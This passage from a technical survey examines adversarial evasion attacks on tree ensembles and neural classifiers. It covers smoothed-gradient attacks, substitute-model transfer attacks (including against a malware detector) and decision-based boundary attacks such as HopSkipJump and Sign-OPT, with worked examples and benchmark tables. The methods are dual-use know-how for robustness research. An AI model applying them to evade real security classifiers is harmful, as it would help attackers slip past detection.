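At a temperature of 0.25, the boundary is nearly in the right place, but the slope is almost useless. An attacker who adds the slope of stump 1 to x1 at every step needs 23 steps to pass the threshold at temperature 1 and about 185,000 at temperature 0.25. FGSM and PGD avoid this delay because they use only the sign of the slope, but they then move x2 as fast as x1. At a temperature of 0.03, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the slope of stump 1 to exactly zero, the same slope it has without smoothing.

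High temperatures give usable gradients but misplace the decision boundary. At temperature 8, the smoothed model already gives the victim example (0, 0) the positive label, so an attack on it would stop before changing the input. The problem is less obvious at temperature 4, where FGSM with ε = 2.7 moves the input to (2.7, 2.7) and changes the label, with a smoothed score of +0.02. In the real model, the score is still −2 because neither feature has reached its threshold. Partial crossings don't change the real trees' output, but the smoothed model counts 42% of the first crossing and 25% of the second, which together are just enough to change the sign.

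An error in the other direction harms the attack less. At temperature 1, the smoothed label changes only at 4.69, so the attacker overshoots but still lands in an adversarial cell. With white-box access, the attacker can compute that cell and move to the point in it closest to the original input, which reduces the distortion to just over 4.

Castiglione and colleagues found the same trade-off on real data. A temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, at which the sigmoids are nearly flat. On German credit records, however, a temperature of 1 did badly because many adversarial examples for the smoothed model didn't fool the original one. Because of this trade-off, they chose the temperature by grid search. A tester who does the same has to run the attack several times and check the results of each run against the original trees.

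### Noise and sampled paths

Even at a good temperature, the smoothed surface keeps some of its plateaus, and the steepest direction need not lead to the nearest adversarial example. Castiglione and colleagues therefore add noise to the descent:

x(t+1) = (1 ± ξ) · x(t) + ∇J(x(t)).

At each step, ξ is a random number for one randomly chosen feature and zero for all the others. Changing one feature at a time suits a boundary whose faces are nearly perpendicular to the axes. Multiplying the value instead of adding to it keeps the noise proportional to the feature's size. But it also means the noise does nothing to a feature whose value is 0, so at (0, 0) in the example only the gradient can move the input.

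The exact gradient can be slow to compute, because every leaf has a non-zero weight and a tree of depth L can have 2^L leaves. The faster variant walks down each tree once, going right at each node with probability q and left with probability 1 − q. It then multiplies the value of the leaf it reaches by the gradient of the logarithm of that leaf's weight. The average over many walks approaches the exact gradient, because a leaf with weight w is reached with probability w, and the gradient of w equals w times the gradient of log w.

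For stump 1 at x1 = 0 and temperature 1, about 55 walks in 56 end in the left leaf and give an estimate of 0.018. The rest end in the right leaf and give 1.96. The average is the correct 0.053, but no single walk gives an estimate close to it. At temperature 0.25, only about one walk in nine million ends in the right leaf, so sampling has the same problem with rare events as a narrow Gaussian average. Castiglione and colleagues found that one walk per tree was enough in practice. They suspect that the errors cancel out across the many trees in an ensemble.

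### Accuracy and running time

The experiments used random forests (100 trees, maximum depth 4) and XGBoost models on credit, salary and breast-cancer data. The limit ε applies to a feature's rank in the training data instead of its raw value. With ε = 0.2, a feature at its median can move anywhere between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The table shows the accuracy (%) after each attack at ε = 0.2, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. GenAttack is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's outputs.

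| Model and data | No attack | Smoothed, all leaves | Smoothed, one path per tree | NES | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, credit | 71.9 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 42.9 |
| Forest, salary | 77.6 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Forest, breast cancer | 95.4 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| XGBoost, credit | 75.3 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 25.4 |
| XGBoost, salary | 85.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Random changes within the same limits left the breast-cancer forest with 89.9% accuracy and the XGBoost salary model with 44.7%, so the smoothed gradient does carry information. It isn't much better than what NES gets from scores alone, and on the XGBoost credit model GenAttack did far better than both. Noise helped most on that model, where the descent left 36.3% accuracy with it and 42.5% without it. This gain is uncertain, because results there varied by eight or nine points between the three data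 splits. In every other case at ε = 0.2, noise improved the attack by at most 1.5 points.

The main advantage is speed. On random forests, the version that sums over all leaves ran more than ten times as fast as NES and over 100 times as fast as GenAttack. Sampling paths made it another two to eight times faster. The trees were shallow, with at most 16 leaves each, and sampling should save more time on deeper ones. But the faster attack needs white-box access, so the comparison matters mostly to a model's owner.

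The experiments also provide little evidence about minimal distortion. They measure how many inputs change label within a generous limit, and they include no exact method to show how far the adversarial examples are from r*.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker without the model file can train a substitute by querying the model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) first query the target model for the labels of 100 images of handwritten digits. They train a substitute on these labels, then copy every image and shift each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that the substitute's gradient indicates. They query the target for the copies' labels, train a new substitute on the larger set, and repeat the procedure.

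Because the set doubles every round, this takes 800 queries after three rounds, 6,400 after six and 102,400 after ten. Papernot and colleagues reduced the ten-round total to 3,600 by copying only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third. The attacker makes these queries only once. Each new victim example then needs only local computation and one query to check the result, while a boundary-walking attack needs a new run of queries for every example.

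A single decision tree was the hardest of the five targets to imitate. After nine rounds of full doubling, a neural-network substitute gave the same label as the tree on 62.75% of the test images, compared with 78% to 82% for the other four kinds of target. Agreement with the tree fell to 48.62% with the sampling method that used fewer queries and a step that periodically changed sign. Substitutes based on logistic regression, a linear classifier, agreed with the tree on only 34% to 42% of the images.

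Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree's lack of a derivative could explain this, but it can't be the whole explanation. The substitute is trained only on labels, which change in steps for every kind of target. One of the easily imitated targets was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns the label of the closest training image and also has no useful derivative. The tree's axis-aligned staircase boundary may be the more important difference.

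### Transfer to and from trees

Adversarial examples transfer when they fool a model other than the one they were made for. In a separate experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on the same 50,000 digit images and tested each one on adversarial examples made for the others. The decision tree was the most vulnerable, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which model the examples were made for. Examples made for logistic regression fooled it 87.42% of the time.

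So the model that was hardest to imitate was also the easiest to fool. One possible reason is that FGSM could shift every pixel by a quarter of its full range, enough to cross many thresholds even if the gradient points in a poor direction. The experiment has no comparison with random changes of the same size, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the gradient. It also covers only one tree, and an ensemble may be less sensitive to an input taking the wrong branch at a few splits.

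To test transfer from decision trees, Papernot and colleagues made adversarial examples by finding a nearby leaf with a different label and changing only the features tested on the path to it. These changes were less than a tenth as large in ℓ1 as those made with the other models. They trained five trees on separate sets of 10,000 images, and examples made for one tree transferred less reliably to the other four than examples did between neural networks or between logistic regressions. A change that just crosses one tree's threshold has no effect on another tree if that tree has a slightly more distant threshold for the feature or doesn't use the feature.

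The same problem affects substitutes that imitate the target almost perfectly. Suppose a substitute for stump 1 has its threshold at 3.9 instead of 4. If only 1% of ordinary inputs lie between the two values, the two models give the same output on the other 99%. An attack that starts below 3.9 and looks for the smallest change will stop just past 3.9, so every example it produces will fail on the real stump. An attacker who goes on to 4.1 will succeed every time. Overshooting helps examples transfer, but it adds distortion, so a successful transfer attack can give a very loose upper bound on r*.

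Overshooting isn't a problem when features have only two values, since any change crosses every threshold between them. Zhang and colleagues describe another group's attack on ensembles whose inputs and tree outputs are all binary. The attack assigns each feature a weight and aims to change as few as possible. Its black-box version trains substitute models first. For such an attack, the substitute has to identify the important features but doesn't have to reproduce the exact thresholds.

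### Transfer results from 2025 and 2026

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a malware detector, a random forest of 200 trees that used 30 features of Windows program files. They trained a small neural network on the forest's labels, using a dataset with 9,693 training files. The procedure took less than 15 minutes on ordinary hardware. The network was 74% accurate, compared with 88% for the forest.

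The forest misclassified up to 52.9% of the FGSM examples made on this network and up to 45.2% of the PGD examples. These figures include the 11.8% of files that the forest got wrong without any attack, so the best attack lowered accuracy by about 41 points.

Alevcan and colleagues attribute FGSM's lead to overfitting, arguing that PGD, over its ten steps, adapts to peculiarities of the network that the forest doesn't share. But PGD may also have crossed fewer of the thresholds that bound the forest's boxes, since FGSM normally moves every feature by the full ε, while PGD's changes were on average 21% smaller in ℓ2. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it included no test of random changes, or of PGD changes scaled up to the size of FGSM's.

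*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares its attacks with random noise. Its surrogates' predictions matched those of their targets about 98% to 99% of the time. On traffic from internet-connected devices, the optimised changes fooled XGBoost in 64.7% of cases at ε = 0.50, compared with 26.1% for random noise within the same limit. The optimised direction clearly helps, but noise alone achieves about two-fifths of the attack's success rate. More than a third of the attacks failed despite the close agreement between models and the large limit.

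The choice of substitute model can matter more than any other factor. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) used an attack that tries gradient steps first and then a genetic search, while respecting constraints such as dependencies between features. Only the search can run directly on trees, because the gradient steps need a differentiable model. They also ran the full attack on several neural networks and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the trees. The table gives the percentage of positive cases that each tree ensemble still recognised, with the most successful neural network for each row.

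| Data and target | No attack | Attack on the target itself | Best neural network as stand-in | Other tree ensemble as stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 39.2 |
| Credit, XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 42.1 |
| Phishing, random forest | 95.9 | 48.3 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 97.4 | 16.3 | 46.6 | 63.0 |

On the credit data, using a neural network's gradient to attack the forest worked better than searching the forest directly, but on the phishing data it worked much worse. In all four rows, the other tree ensemble was a worse substitute than the best neural network, even though the two ensembles' boundaries have the same kind of corners.

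These are also the best stand-ins in hindsight, and an attacker who can't test every candidate may choose a poor one. XGBoost still recognised 58.5% of the positive credit cases when the examples were made on a network called STG, compared with 10.2% for the best stand-in. STG was itself hard to fool, so many of the examples made on it had failed even against STG.

Some transferred examples also describe inputs that couldn't exist. Alevcan and colleagues changed feature values without building working program files from them, so they treat their rates as upper estimates. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) removed network-intrusion examples that broke the rules of valid traffic, which cut the measured severity of one neural-network attack, DeepFool, against a random forest by 44.18%.

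## How decision-based attacks walk along a boundary

An attacker who sees only labels can search for the decision boundary directly, without a substitute model. A boundary-walking attack starts from an input that the model misclassifies, which may be far from the victim example, and moves it closer, querying the model to check that the label stays wrong. The attacker has a valid adversarial example at every stage and can stop whenever the queries run out.

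Later attacks build on four algorithms from 2017 to 2019: Boundary Attack, OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. All four minimise ℓ2 distortion in their basic form. Their moves are easy to follow on the two-stump model, where the victim example is (0, 0) and the label changes as soon as x1 passes 4 or x2 passes 7.

### Boundary Attack: random moves and rejection

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Boundary Attack. On images, it starts by drawing every pixel at random until the model misclassifies the result. Each iteration then has four steps:

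1. Draw a random bell-curve number for every feature, and rescale the list so that its length is a set fraction of the current distance to the victim example.
2. Add the list to the current input, then move the result onto the sphere around the victim example that passes through the current input. This is a sideways step, because the distance stays the same. Query the new point.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the victim example and query again.
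4. Keep the new point if it is adversarial. Otherwise discard it and return to the old one.

Suppose the current input is (4.01, 3), just past the first threshold and 5.01 away from the victim example. A sideways step of half a unit leads to either (4.29, 2.59) or (3.69, 3.38). The first point is still adversarial, and a 5% step towards the victim example moves it to (4.07, 2.46), at a distance of 4.76. The second point has the correct label, so the attack discards it and has used a query without moving.

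The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of small sideways steps should stay adversarial. If far fewer do, the boundary isn't flat at the scale of the step, so the attack shortens the step; it lengthens the step if half or more do. The inward step also shrinks when it fails too often and grows when it nearly always succeeds. The attack has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

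Each iteration uses only one or two queries, but the attack needs a great many iterations. On ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries per image. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed 16,000 evaluations of the network and as many gradient computations. Many of the decision-based attack's queries go to rejected proposals, which it uses only to adjust its step sizes.

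The result can also depend on chance. Ten runs on the same photograph ended in two different local minima, at similar distances from the original. A local minimum is an adversarial example that no small permitted move can bring closer to the original, though a closer one may exist elsewhere. Brendel and colleagues give no convergence theorem.

### OPT: searching over directions

Cheng and colleagues search for a direction instead of a point. Their attack, OPT, minimises the ray distance

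g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x0 + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ f(x0).

This is the distance from the victim example to the first label change in direction θ. In the two-stump example, g is 4 in direction (1, 0) and 7 in direction (0, 1). In direction (4, 3), the ray leaves the correct region at (4, 3), so g is 5. It is also 5 in direction (8, 6), because the length of θ doesn't matter. In direction (−1, 0), the label never changes and g is infinite. The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimal ℓ2 distortion r*.

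Labels are discrete, but g can take any positive value, so an attacker can measure whether turning the ray slightly brings the boundary closer. Each measurement takes several queries. For the starting direction, OPT queries points at equal steps along the ray until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval between the last two points. With steps of length 1 in direction (4, 3), the sixth query is the first with a wrong label, because the fifth, at (4, 3), still goes left at the threshold. Ten halvings between 5 and 6 then give 5.001, for a total of 16 queries. If the steps are too long, OPT can skip over a thin adversarial cell and find a label change further out.

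OPT starts each later measurement by querying the new direction at the previous distance. If the label is correct, it increases the distance by 1% at a time until the label is wrong. Otherwise, it reduces the distance by 1% at a time until the label is correct. It then repeatedly halves the last interval until it reaches the tolerance. At a distance of 5 and with a tolerance of 0.0001, this takes about 11 queries when one 1% change is enough.

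To estimate the gradient of g, OPT adds a small random change to the direction:

( g(θ + βu) − g(θ) ) / β · u,

where u is a list of bell-curve numbers and β is 0.005. With θ = (0.8, 0.6) and u = (0, 1), g rises from 5 to 5.015, and the estimated slope is 3.0. The exact gradient at this θ is (−2.25, 3). A step of 0.1 times the gradient, taken downhill, leads to direction (1.025, 0.3) and lowers g to 4.17.

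A single random direction gives a very noisy estimate when there are many features, so OPT averages the estimates from 20 directions. Each direction takes 11 queries, so one gradient estimate takes about 220. A line search, which measures g at different step sizes, adds more queries. The measurements also have to be precise, because OPT divides their difference by 0.005. An error of 0.0001 in one measurement becomes an error of 0.02 in the slope.

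### Sign-OPT: one query per direction

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ray distance but checks only whether it rises or falls, not by how much, which takes one query. The attack goes to the old distance g(θ) in the new direction θ + βu and checks the label there. The sign is +1 if the label is correct, because the boundary is further away in that direction, and −1 if the label is wrong, because the boundary is nearer.

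In the example with θ = (0.8, 0.6) and g = 5, moving θ slightly along u = (0, 1) gives the point (3.988, 3.016). The label there is correct, so the sign is +1. With u = (0, −1), the point is (4.012, 2.984), the label is wrong, and the sign is −1. Sign-OPT multiplies each u by its sign, averages the products and moves θ the opposite way. Both queries therefore lower the second entry of θ, which is the right direction.

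The complete procedure is:

1. Measure g in 100 random directions and start from the best one.
2. Draw 200 random changes u and spend one query on each to get its sign.
3. Average the signed changes and move θ against the result, using a line search for the step size.
4. Measure g in the new direction by bisection, as in OPT, and go back to step 2.

Sign-OPT gets the signs of 200 slopes with roughly as many queries as OPT uses to measure 20. It doesn't need their exact sizes because the average of many signed directions still points roughly along the gradient. Cheng and colleagues tried other numbers of directions per iteration. The number didn't affect the attack's final distance from the original input, but using too few directions made the estimates noisy and slowed convergence. They also tried a variant that looks for a gradient consistent with all the signs at once, and it performed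 about the same.

On a neural network for handwritten digits, Sign-OPT reached an average ℓ2 distortion of 1.09 within 14,000 queries, compared with 1.76 for OPT and 2.13 for Boundary Attack. The gap was larger on ResNet-50, where Sign-OPT reached 2.99 after 30,000 queries, OPT 16.77 and Boundary Attack 17.40. All the models in the Sign-OPT experiments were neural networks.

### HopSkipJump: estimating which way the boundary faces

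*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) returns to moving a point, but uses batches of random probes to choose the direction. It describes the boundary using a score difference S, the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original class. An input is adversarial when S is positive, and the attacker sees only the sign of S. At a smooth boundary, the gradient of S points into the adversarial region along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Each iteration has three stages.

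To reach the boundary, the attack repeatedly halves the line segment between the current adversarial input and the victim example, each time keeping the half whose ends have different labels. It stops at a point just inside the adversarial region. For 784 features this takes 15 queries, since the tolerance shrinks as the number of features grows.

To estimate the normal to the boundary in iteration t, the attack draws 100·√t random directions of length 1 and queries a point a short way along each. Each probe's length is the current distance divided by the number of features, or about 0.006 for a distance of 5 and 784 features. A probe counts +1 if it is adversarial and −1 if it isn't. The attack subtracts the average of these values from each one, multiplies each random direction by its adjusted value and averages the results. The subtraction matters because the starting point lies slightly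 on the adversarial side. If 60 of 100 probes are adversarial, the average is 0.2, so adversarial probes count 0.8 and the others −1.2.

The attack steps away from the boundary along the estimated normal, by the current distance to the victim example divided by √t. If the new point isn't adversarial, the attack halves the step until the point is. The next iteration begins with another bisection towards the victim example.

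The step moves the attack away from the victim example, but the return to the boundary brings it closer than it was before the step. Suppose the victim example is at (0, 0) and the attack is at (4, 3), at a distance of 5, and estimates the normal correctly as (1, 0). The first step has length 5 and reaches (9, 3). The line from there to the victim example crosses the boundary at (4, 1.33), at a distance of 4.22. The second step has length 4.22/√2 = 2.98, and the return ends at (4, 0.76), at a distance of 4.07.

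Most of the queries are probes. The number of probes per iteration grows from 100 in the first to 500 in the 25th, which makes later estimates more precise. The first 25 iterations use about 8,600 probes in total, and a budget of 25,000 queries is enough for roughly 50 iterations.

Chen and colleagues compared the attack with Boundary Attack and OPT on several neural networks. The table shows the median ℓ2 distortion for two of these networks.

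| Model | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | OPT | 6.79 | 3.76 | 2.07 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump's advantage is largest when queries are scarce. On the digits, Boundary Attack almost matched it after 20,000 queries. In the Sign-OPT paper's own comparison, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended slightly closer to the victim example.

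### What the convergence theorems assume

The theorems for OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are about reaching a stationary point, which may be a local minimum far from the nearest adversarial example.

OPT's theorem requires g to have a Lipschitz gradient and the measurement errors to be small enough. A function is Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input, so a Lipschitz gradient means that the slopes of g change gradually and g has no kinks. Under these conditions, OPT needs on the order of d/δ² iterations for d features to bring the average squared length of the gradient down to δ². If g is Lipschitz but its gradient isn't, Cheng and colleagues give a weaker bound on the order of d²/δ³, without writing out the proof. Ignoring constants, the weaker bound is d/δ times as large, which is 7,840 times for 784 features and δ = 0.1. Each iteration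 takes hundreds of queries.

Sign-OPT's theorem also requires a Lipschitz gradient, and in addition a limit on the gradient's length and random errors with a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. After T iterations with Q random directions each, the expected length of the gradient is at most on the order of

√d/√T + d/√Q.

Running the attack longer shrinks only the first term. With 784 features and Q = 200, the second term is 55, ignoring constants, and reducing it to 1 would take about 615,000 queries per iteration. The bound is therefore not very informative for the settings people use, even on a smooth model.

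HopSkipJump's theorem assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient of S, so it does not account for errors from the random probes. It applies to two-class models and requires S to be twice differentiable with a locally Lipschitz gradient. The gradient's length must also stay above some positive constant everywhere on the boundary. Under these conditions, the line from the victim example to the current point gradually aligns with the normal to the boundary. The theorem uses steps equal to the current distance divided by t^q, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The algorithm uses q = 1/2, just outside this range, which worked best when Chen and colleagues tested several step sizes. A separate result shows that the average probe estimate approaches the direction of the true gradient as the probes get shorter, if the gradient is Lipschitz near the boundary.

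### Why the attacks run on trees without the guarantees

These attacks need only one misclassified input and a model that returns labels. They bisect a line whose two ends have different labels. The midpoint shares its label with one end, so half of the line still has a different label at each end, and the attack bisects that half next. Bisection doesn't require a continuous score or a point where the score is zero, and on a tree ensemble it ends within a tiny distance of a face.

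For the same reason, flat cells don't stop these attacks the way they stop ZOO. HopSkipJump places its probes around a point on the boundary, where even very short probes land on both sides. Sign-OPT also queries close to the boundary.

The step-shaped score isn't a serious obstacle to the theorems either. A tree ensemble's S isn't twice differentiable, but the attack uses only labels, and any function with the same sign as S would produce the same labels. Near the middle of the face at x1 = 4, the two-stump score has the same sign as the function x1 − 4, which is smooth and has a gradient of length 1. On a single flat face, the attacks therefore behave as they would on a linear classifier.

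This replacement fails at a corner. If a smooth function equals zero at a point and its gradient there is non-zero, its zero surface is smooth around that point. So no function that meets HopSkipJump's conditions can reproduce the labels around the corner (4, 7). The ray distance g also has a problem at the corner. It is smooth for rays that hit the inside of one face, but its slope jumps when the ray passes through the corner, so its gradient isn't Lipschitz there. Cheng and colleagues plotted g for a GBDT with two features and describe it as continuous, but a continuous function can still have kinks. With other arrangements of cells, g can even jump when a ray just misses an adversarial cell, and then OPT's weaker bound doesn't apply either.

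Experiments show that missing gradients alone don't stop decision-based attacks. Brendel and colleagues tested Boundary Attack on neural networks with defensive distillation, a training method that leaves the loss with almost no usable gradient. FGSM failed on these networks, but Boundary Attack still succeeded. On handwritten digits, its median squared distortion per pixel was 0.0042 with the defence and 0.0036 without it.

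Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack on random forests that classify digit images after a fixed cut-off turns every pixel into 0 or 1. With the cut-off at 0.1, about 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within an ℓ2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. This is easy to achieve, however, since adding 0.1 to all 784 pixels moves the image by only 2.8. With the cut-off at 0.5, HopSkipJump needed 3,000 queries to reach a median distance of 3, while Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that Boundary Attack wasted queries on its random walk. They also note that "gradient direction" would need a different definition for such a model. They didn't compute r* for these forests, so it is unclear how much closer the nearest adversarial examples were.

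### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks keep the ray distance but change how the search chooses its next direction. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, add momentum to Sign-OPT. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second direction that accumulates earlier updates. In each iteration it proceeds as follows:

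1. Mix the current direction with the accumulated one to get a "lookahead" direction.
2. Combine the signs from many single queries into one vector, as in Sign-OPT, but starting from the lookahead direction.
3. Measure how steeply g changes along this vector, using bisection.
4. Update the current direction with the measured slope, and update the accumulated direction with a larger multiple of it, chosen so that the estimate equals the true gradient on average.

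A second version, PARS-OPT, adds the gradients of differentiable substitute models to the random directions and measures the slope of the target's g along each direction. Xu and colleagues tested both versions on neural networks for images, including the image-and-text model CLIP and networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distortion after 10,000 queries for two undefended networks.

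| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 |
| PARS-OPT with two substitutes | 3.05 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helped on one network and slightly hurt on the other. The substitutes brought most of the improvement, and their value against a tree ensemble would depend on how well a differentiable model can approximate the ensemble.

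Xu and colleagues prove faster convergence for an idealised version of the attack, with error falling as 1/T² after T iterations. The proof assumes that g is smooth and convex, where convex means that its value halfway between two inputs is never above the average of its values at the two. But g isn't convex even when the boundary is a single flat face. In the two-stump example, g is 5 in direction (8, 6) and 4 in direction (1, 0), but at the midpoint (4.5, 3) it is 4.81, above the average of 4.5. Because g doesn't depend on the length of θ, one can construct a similar case for any model where g is continuous and two directions have different ray distances. The theorem may help explain why momentum works, but it doesn't guarantee the 1/T² rate for a real neural network or tree ensemble.

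Another group of attacks does not estimate gradients. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attacker can restrict the search to directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, so that every feature changes by the same amount. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two earlier attacks of this type. RayS starts with +1 everywhere, flips the signs of large blocks of features, then of smaller and smaller ones, and keeps each flip that shortens the ray distance. ADBA saves queries by comparing two flips at the current distance, and shrinks the distance to decide between them only if both are adversarial.

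Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack, changes the starting direction and the blocks. It generates random noise with a mixture of coarse and fine patterns similar to the victim image's, and uses the signs of this noise as the starting direction. Generating this direction takes no queries. On ResNet-50, the boundary was at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 in such directions, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise and 0.518 for RayS's starting direction. DPAttack then flips neighbouring pixels with the same sign as a group, which reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 groups.

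Liu and colleagues' targets include standard and adversarially trained image models, CLIP and commercial image services. Their theory measures how well the search recovers the signs of the loss gradient, but for a tree ensemble this gradient is zero almost everywhere. The flips could still work on trees, since the search only needs to compare ray distances. However, the starting direction and the groups rely on neighbouring pixels affecting the model in similar ways. Neighbouring columns of a loan record usually do not, so these two improvements would probably not carry over to most tabular data.

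## What corners, kinks and local minima do to boundary walking

In the middle of a flat face, a boundary-walking attack works about as well on a tree ensemble as on a linear classifier. But every face ends, either at a corner where the boundary turns or at the edge of an adversarial cell. Near these places, the ray distance g(θ) can have a kink or a jump, and the short probes that set the attack's direction can all return the same label. The examples use small hypothetical models, with numbers worked out by hand rather than taken from experiments.

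### Two valleys with a ridge between them

In the two-stump model, let φ be the angle between the x1 axis and a ray from the victim example (0, 0). The ray crosses x1 = 4 at a distance of 4/cos φ and x2 = 7 at a distance of 7/sin φ, and the label changes at whichever crossing comes first. So between 0 and 90 degrees,

g(φ) = min( 4/cos φ, 7/sin φ ).

| Angle φ | Ray distance g | Threshold crossed first |
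|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | x1 = 4 |
| 30° | 4.62 | x1 = 4 |
| 55° | 6.97 | x1 = 4 |
| 60.3° | 8.06 | both at once |
| 65° | 7.72 | x2 = 7 |
| 75° | 7.25 | x2 = 7 |
| 90° | 7 | x2 = 7 |

At 60.3° the ray passes through the corner (4, 7). Just before this angle, g rises by about 0.25 per degree, and just after it, g falls by about 0.08 per degree. This sudden change of slope is the kink, which here forms a ridge with a valley on either side.

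A walk that takes only small downhill steps ends at the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. From 55° it reaches a distance of 4, but from 65° it drifts to 90° and stops at a distance of 7, which is 75% too far. The labels around (0, 7) don't reveal the mistake, because they would be the same if x2 = 7 were the model's only threshold.

Only directions below 55.2° have a ray distance under 7, so the walk would have to turn by almost 35° in one move to leave this local minimum. OPT's random changes turn a two-feature direction by a fraction of a degree. Boundary Attack would need a sideways step at least 57% as long as its distance from the victim example, but it shortens its steps as it converges. If HopSkipJump's probes are short, it estimates the normal at (0, 7) as (0, 1), steps straight up and returns along the same line to (0, 7).

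The starting direction therefore determines the result. Of the directions on the full circle in which the label changes, 44% lead to the wrong minimum. OPT and Sign-OPT lower this risk by measuring g in 100 random directions and starting from the best one. With two features this almost never fails, because about 31% of all directions have a ray distance below 7.

Starting from the best of many random directions is less reliable when the model has many features. Suppose a model has 784 features, and the label changes when feature 1 passes 4 or any of the other 783 passes 7. Any random direction will have some unusually large entries among those 783, so the ray often crosses one of their thresholds first. The best of 100 random directions leads to feature 1's threshold only about half the time, and otherwise the walk ends at 7.

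### Kinks that come from the norm

The ℓ∞ norm also adds kinks, because it keeps only the largest change. Cheng and colleagues found that this makes g harder to minimise. In the two-stump model, a ray at 65° first changes the label at about (3.26, 7) and a ray at 80° at about (1.23, 7), so the ℓ∞ distance is 7 for both. It is 7 at every angle from 60.3° to 90°, so a walk that starts there has no slope to follow and stays where it is. The distance is also constant between 0° and 45°, but this is harmless because its value there, 4, is the minimum.

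Their remedy is to choose a limit ε and replace the ℓ∞ distance with a smoother quantity. The attack squares the amount by which each feature's change exceeds ε and adds up the squares. Every feature above the limit then contributes to the slope, instead of only the one with the largest change. This helps when many features are over the limit, but in the two-stump model with ε = 5, only x2 exceeds the limit on the far face, by 2. The sum is therefore 4 at every angle there, and the surface is still flat.

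### Where the ray distance jumps

A kink changes the slope of g, but g itself can also jump. Take a single tree with four comparisons that gives the wrong label in two regions:

- x1 above 4 and up to 5, with x2 at most 1;
- x1 above 9, with any x2.

The victim example is again (0, 0). A ray just below 14.0° enters the first region near its corner at (4, 1), at a distance of 4.12. A slightly steeper ray passes above the corner, and the label along it doesn't change until x1 passes 9, at a distance of 9.28, so g more than doubles at a single angle.

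Cheng and colleagues describe g as "still continuous" for the two-feature GBDT they plotted. That may be true of their model, but the four-comparison tree shows that g isn't continuous for every tree model. Their general claim is only that g is "usually continuous", meaning that a small change of direction usually leads to a small change of distance. The four-comparison tree fits this claim, since g jumps at only one of the angles where the label changes.

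Curved boundaries can also cause jumps, so neural networks can have them too. Suppose the first region is a disc of radius 1 around (5, 0) instead of a box. A ray at 11.5° just touches the disc at a distance of 4.90, and a steeper one misses it and continues to 9.19. Near the edge of the disc, g rises more and more steeply before it jumps. Near the corner of the box, its slope stays at about 0.02 per degree right up to the jump, so an attack that measures slopes there can't tell that a jump is close.

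Such a jump badly distorts OPT's gradient estimate. If a random change u carries the ray past the corner, the measured difference is 9.28 − 4.12 = 5.16. OPT's formula then multiplies every entry of u by about 1,030, although the ordinary slope there is about 1 per radian. Averaging over 20 directions still leaves a factor of about 50, and in a model with hundreds of features almost all of the resulting gradient would be noise. OPT's outward search in 1% steps also takes 82 queries here instead of one or two. Sign-OPT's gradient estimate counts the same jump as a single +1, so one jump can't outweigh the other directions.

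A jump in the other direction can make the attack miss a much closer adversarial example. Suppose the walk starts at 20°, where the ray passes above the first region and g is 9.58. The walk turns towards 0° because that lowers g. Below 14.0° the true value of g is close to 4, but OPT's local measurement misses it. The measurement starts at the old distance of about 9.3 and moves inwards only until the label is correct, which happens just inside x1 = 9. OPT then returns a distance slightly above 9. The walk ends at (9, 0), although the same ray passes through an adversarial cell between x1 = 4 and x1 = 5.

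Sign-OPT also runs its one-bit tests near the old distance, so it misses the near cell. HopSkipJump may find the cell by luck, because it bisects the whole line to the victim example. From (10, 0), the first midpoint is (5, 0), which lies in the near cell, and the search ends at 4. From (12, 0), the midpoints are (6, 0) and then (9, 0), both with the correct label, and the search ends at 9.

### HopSkipJump on a face and in a corner

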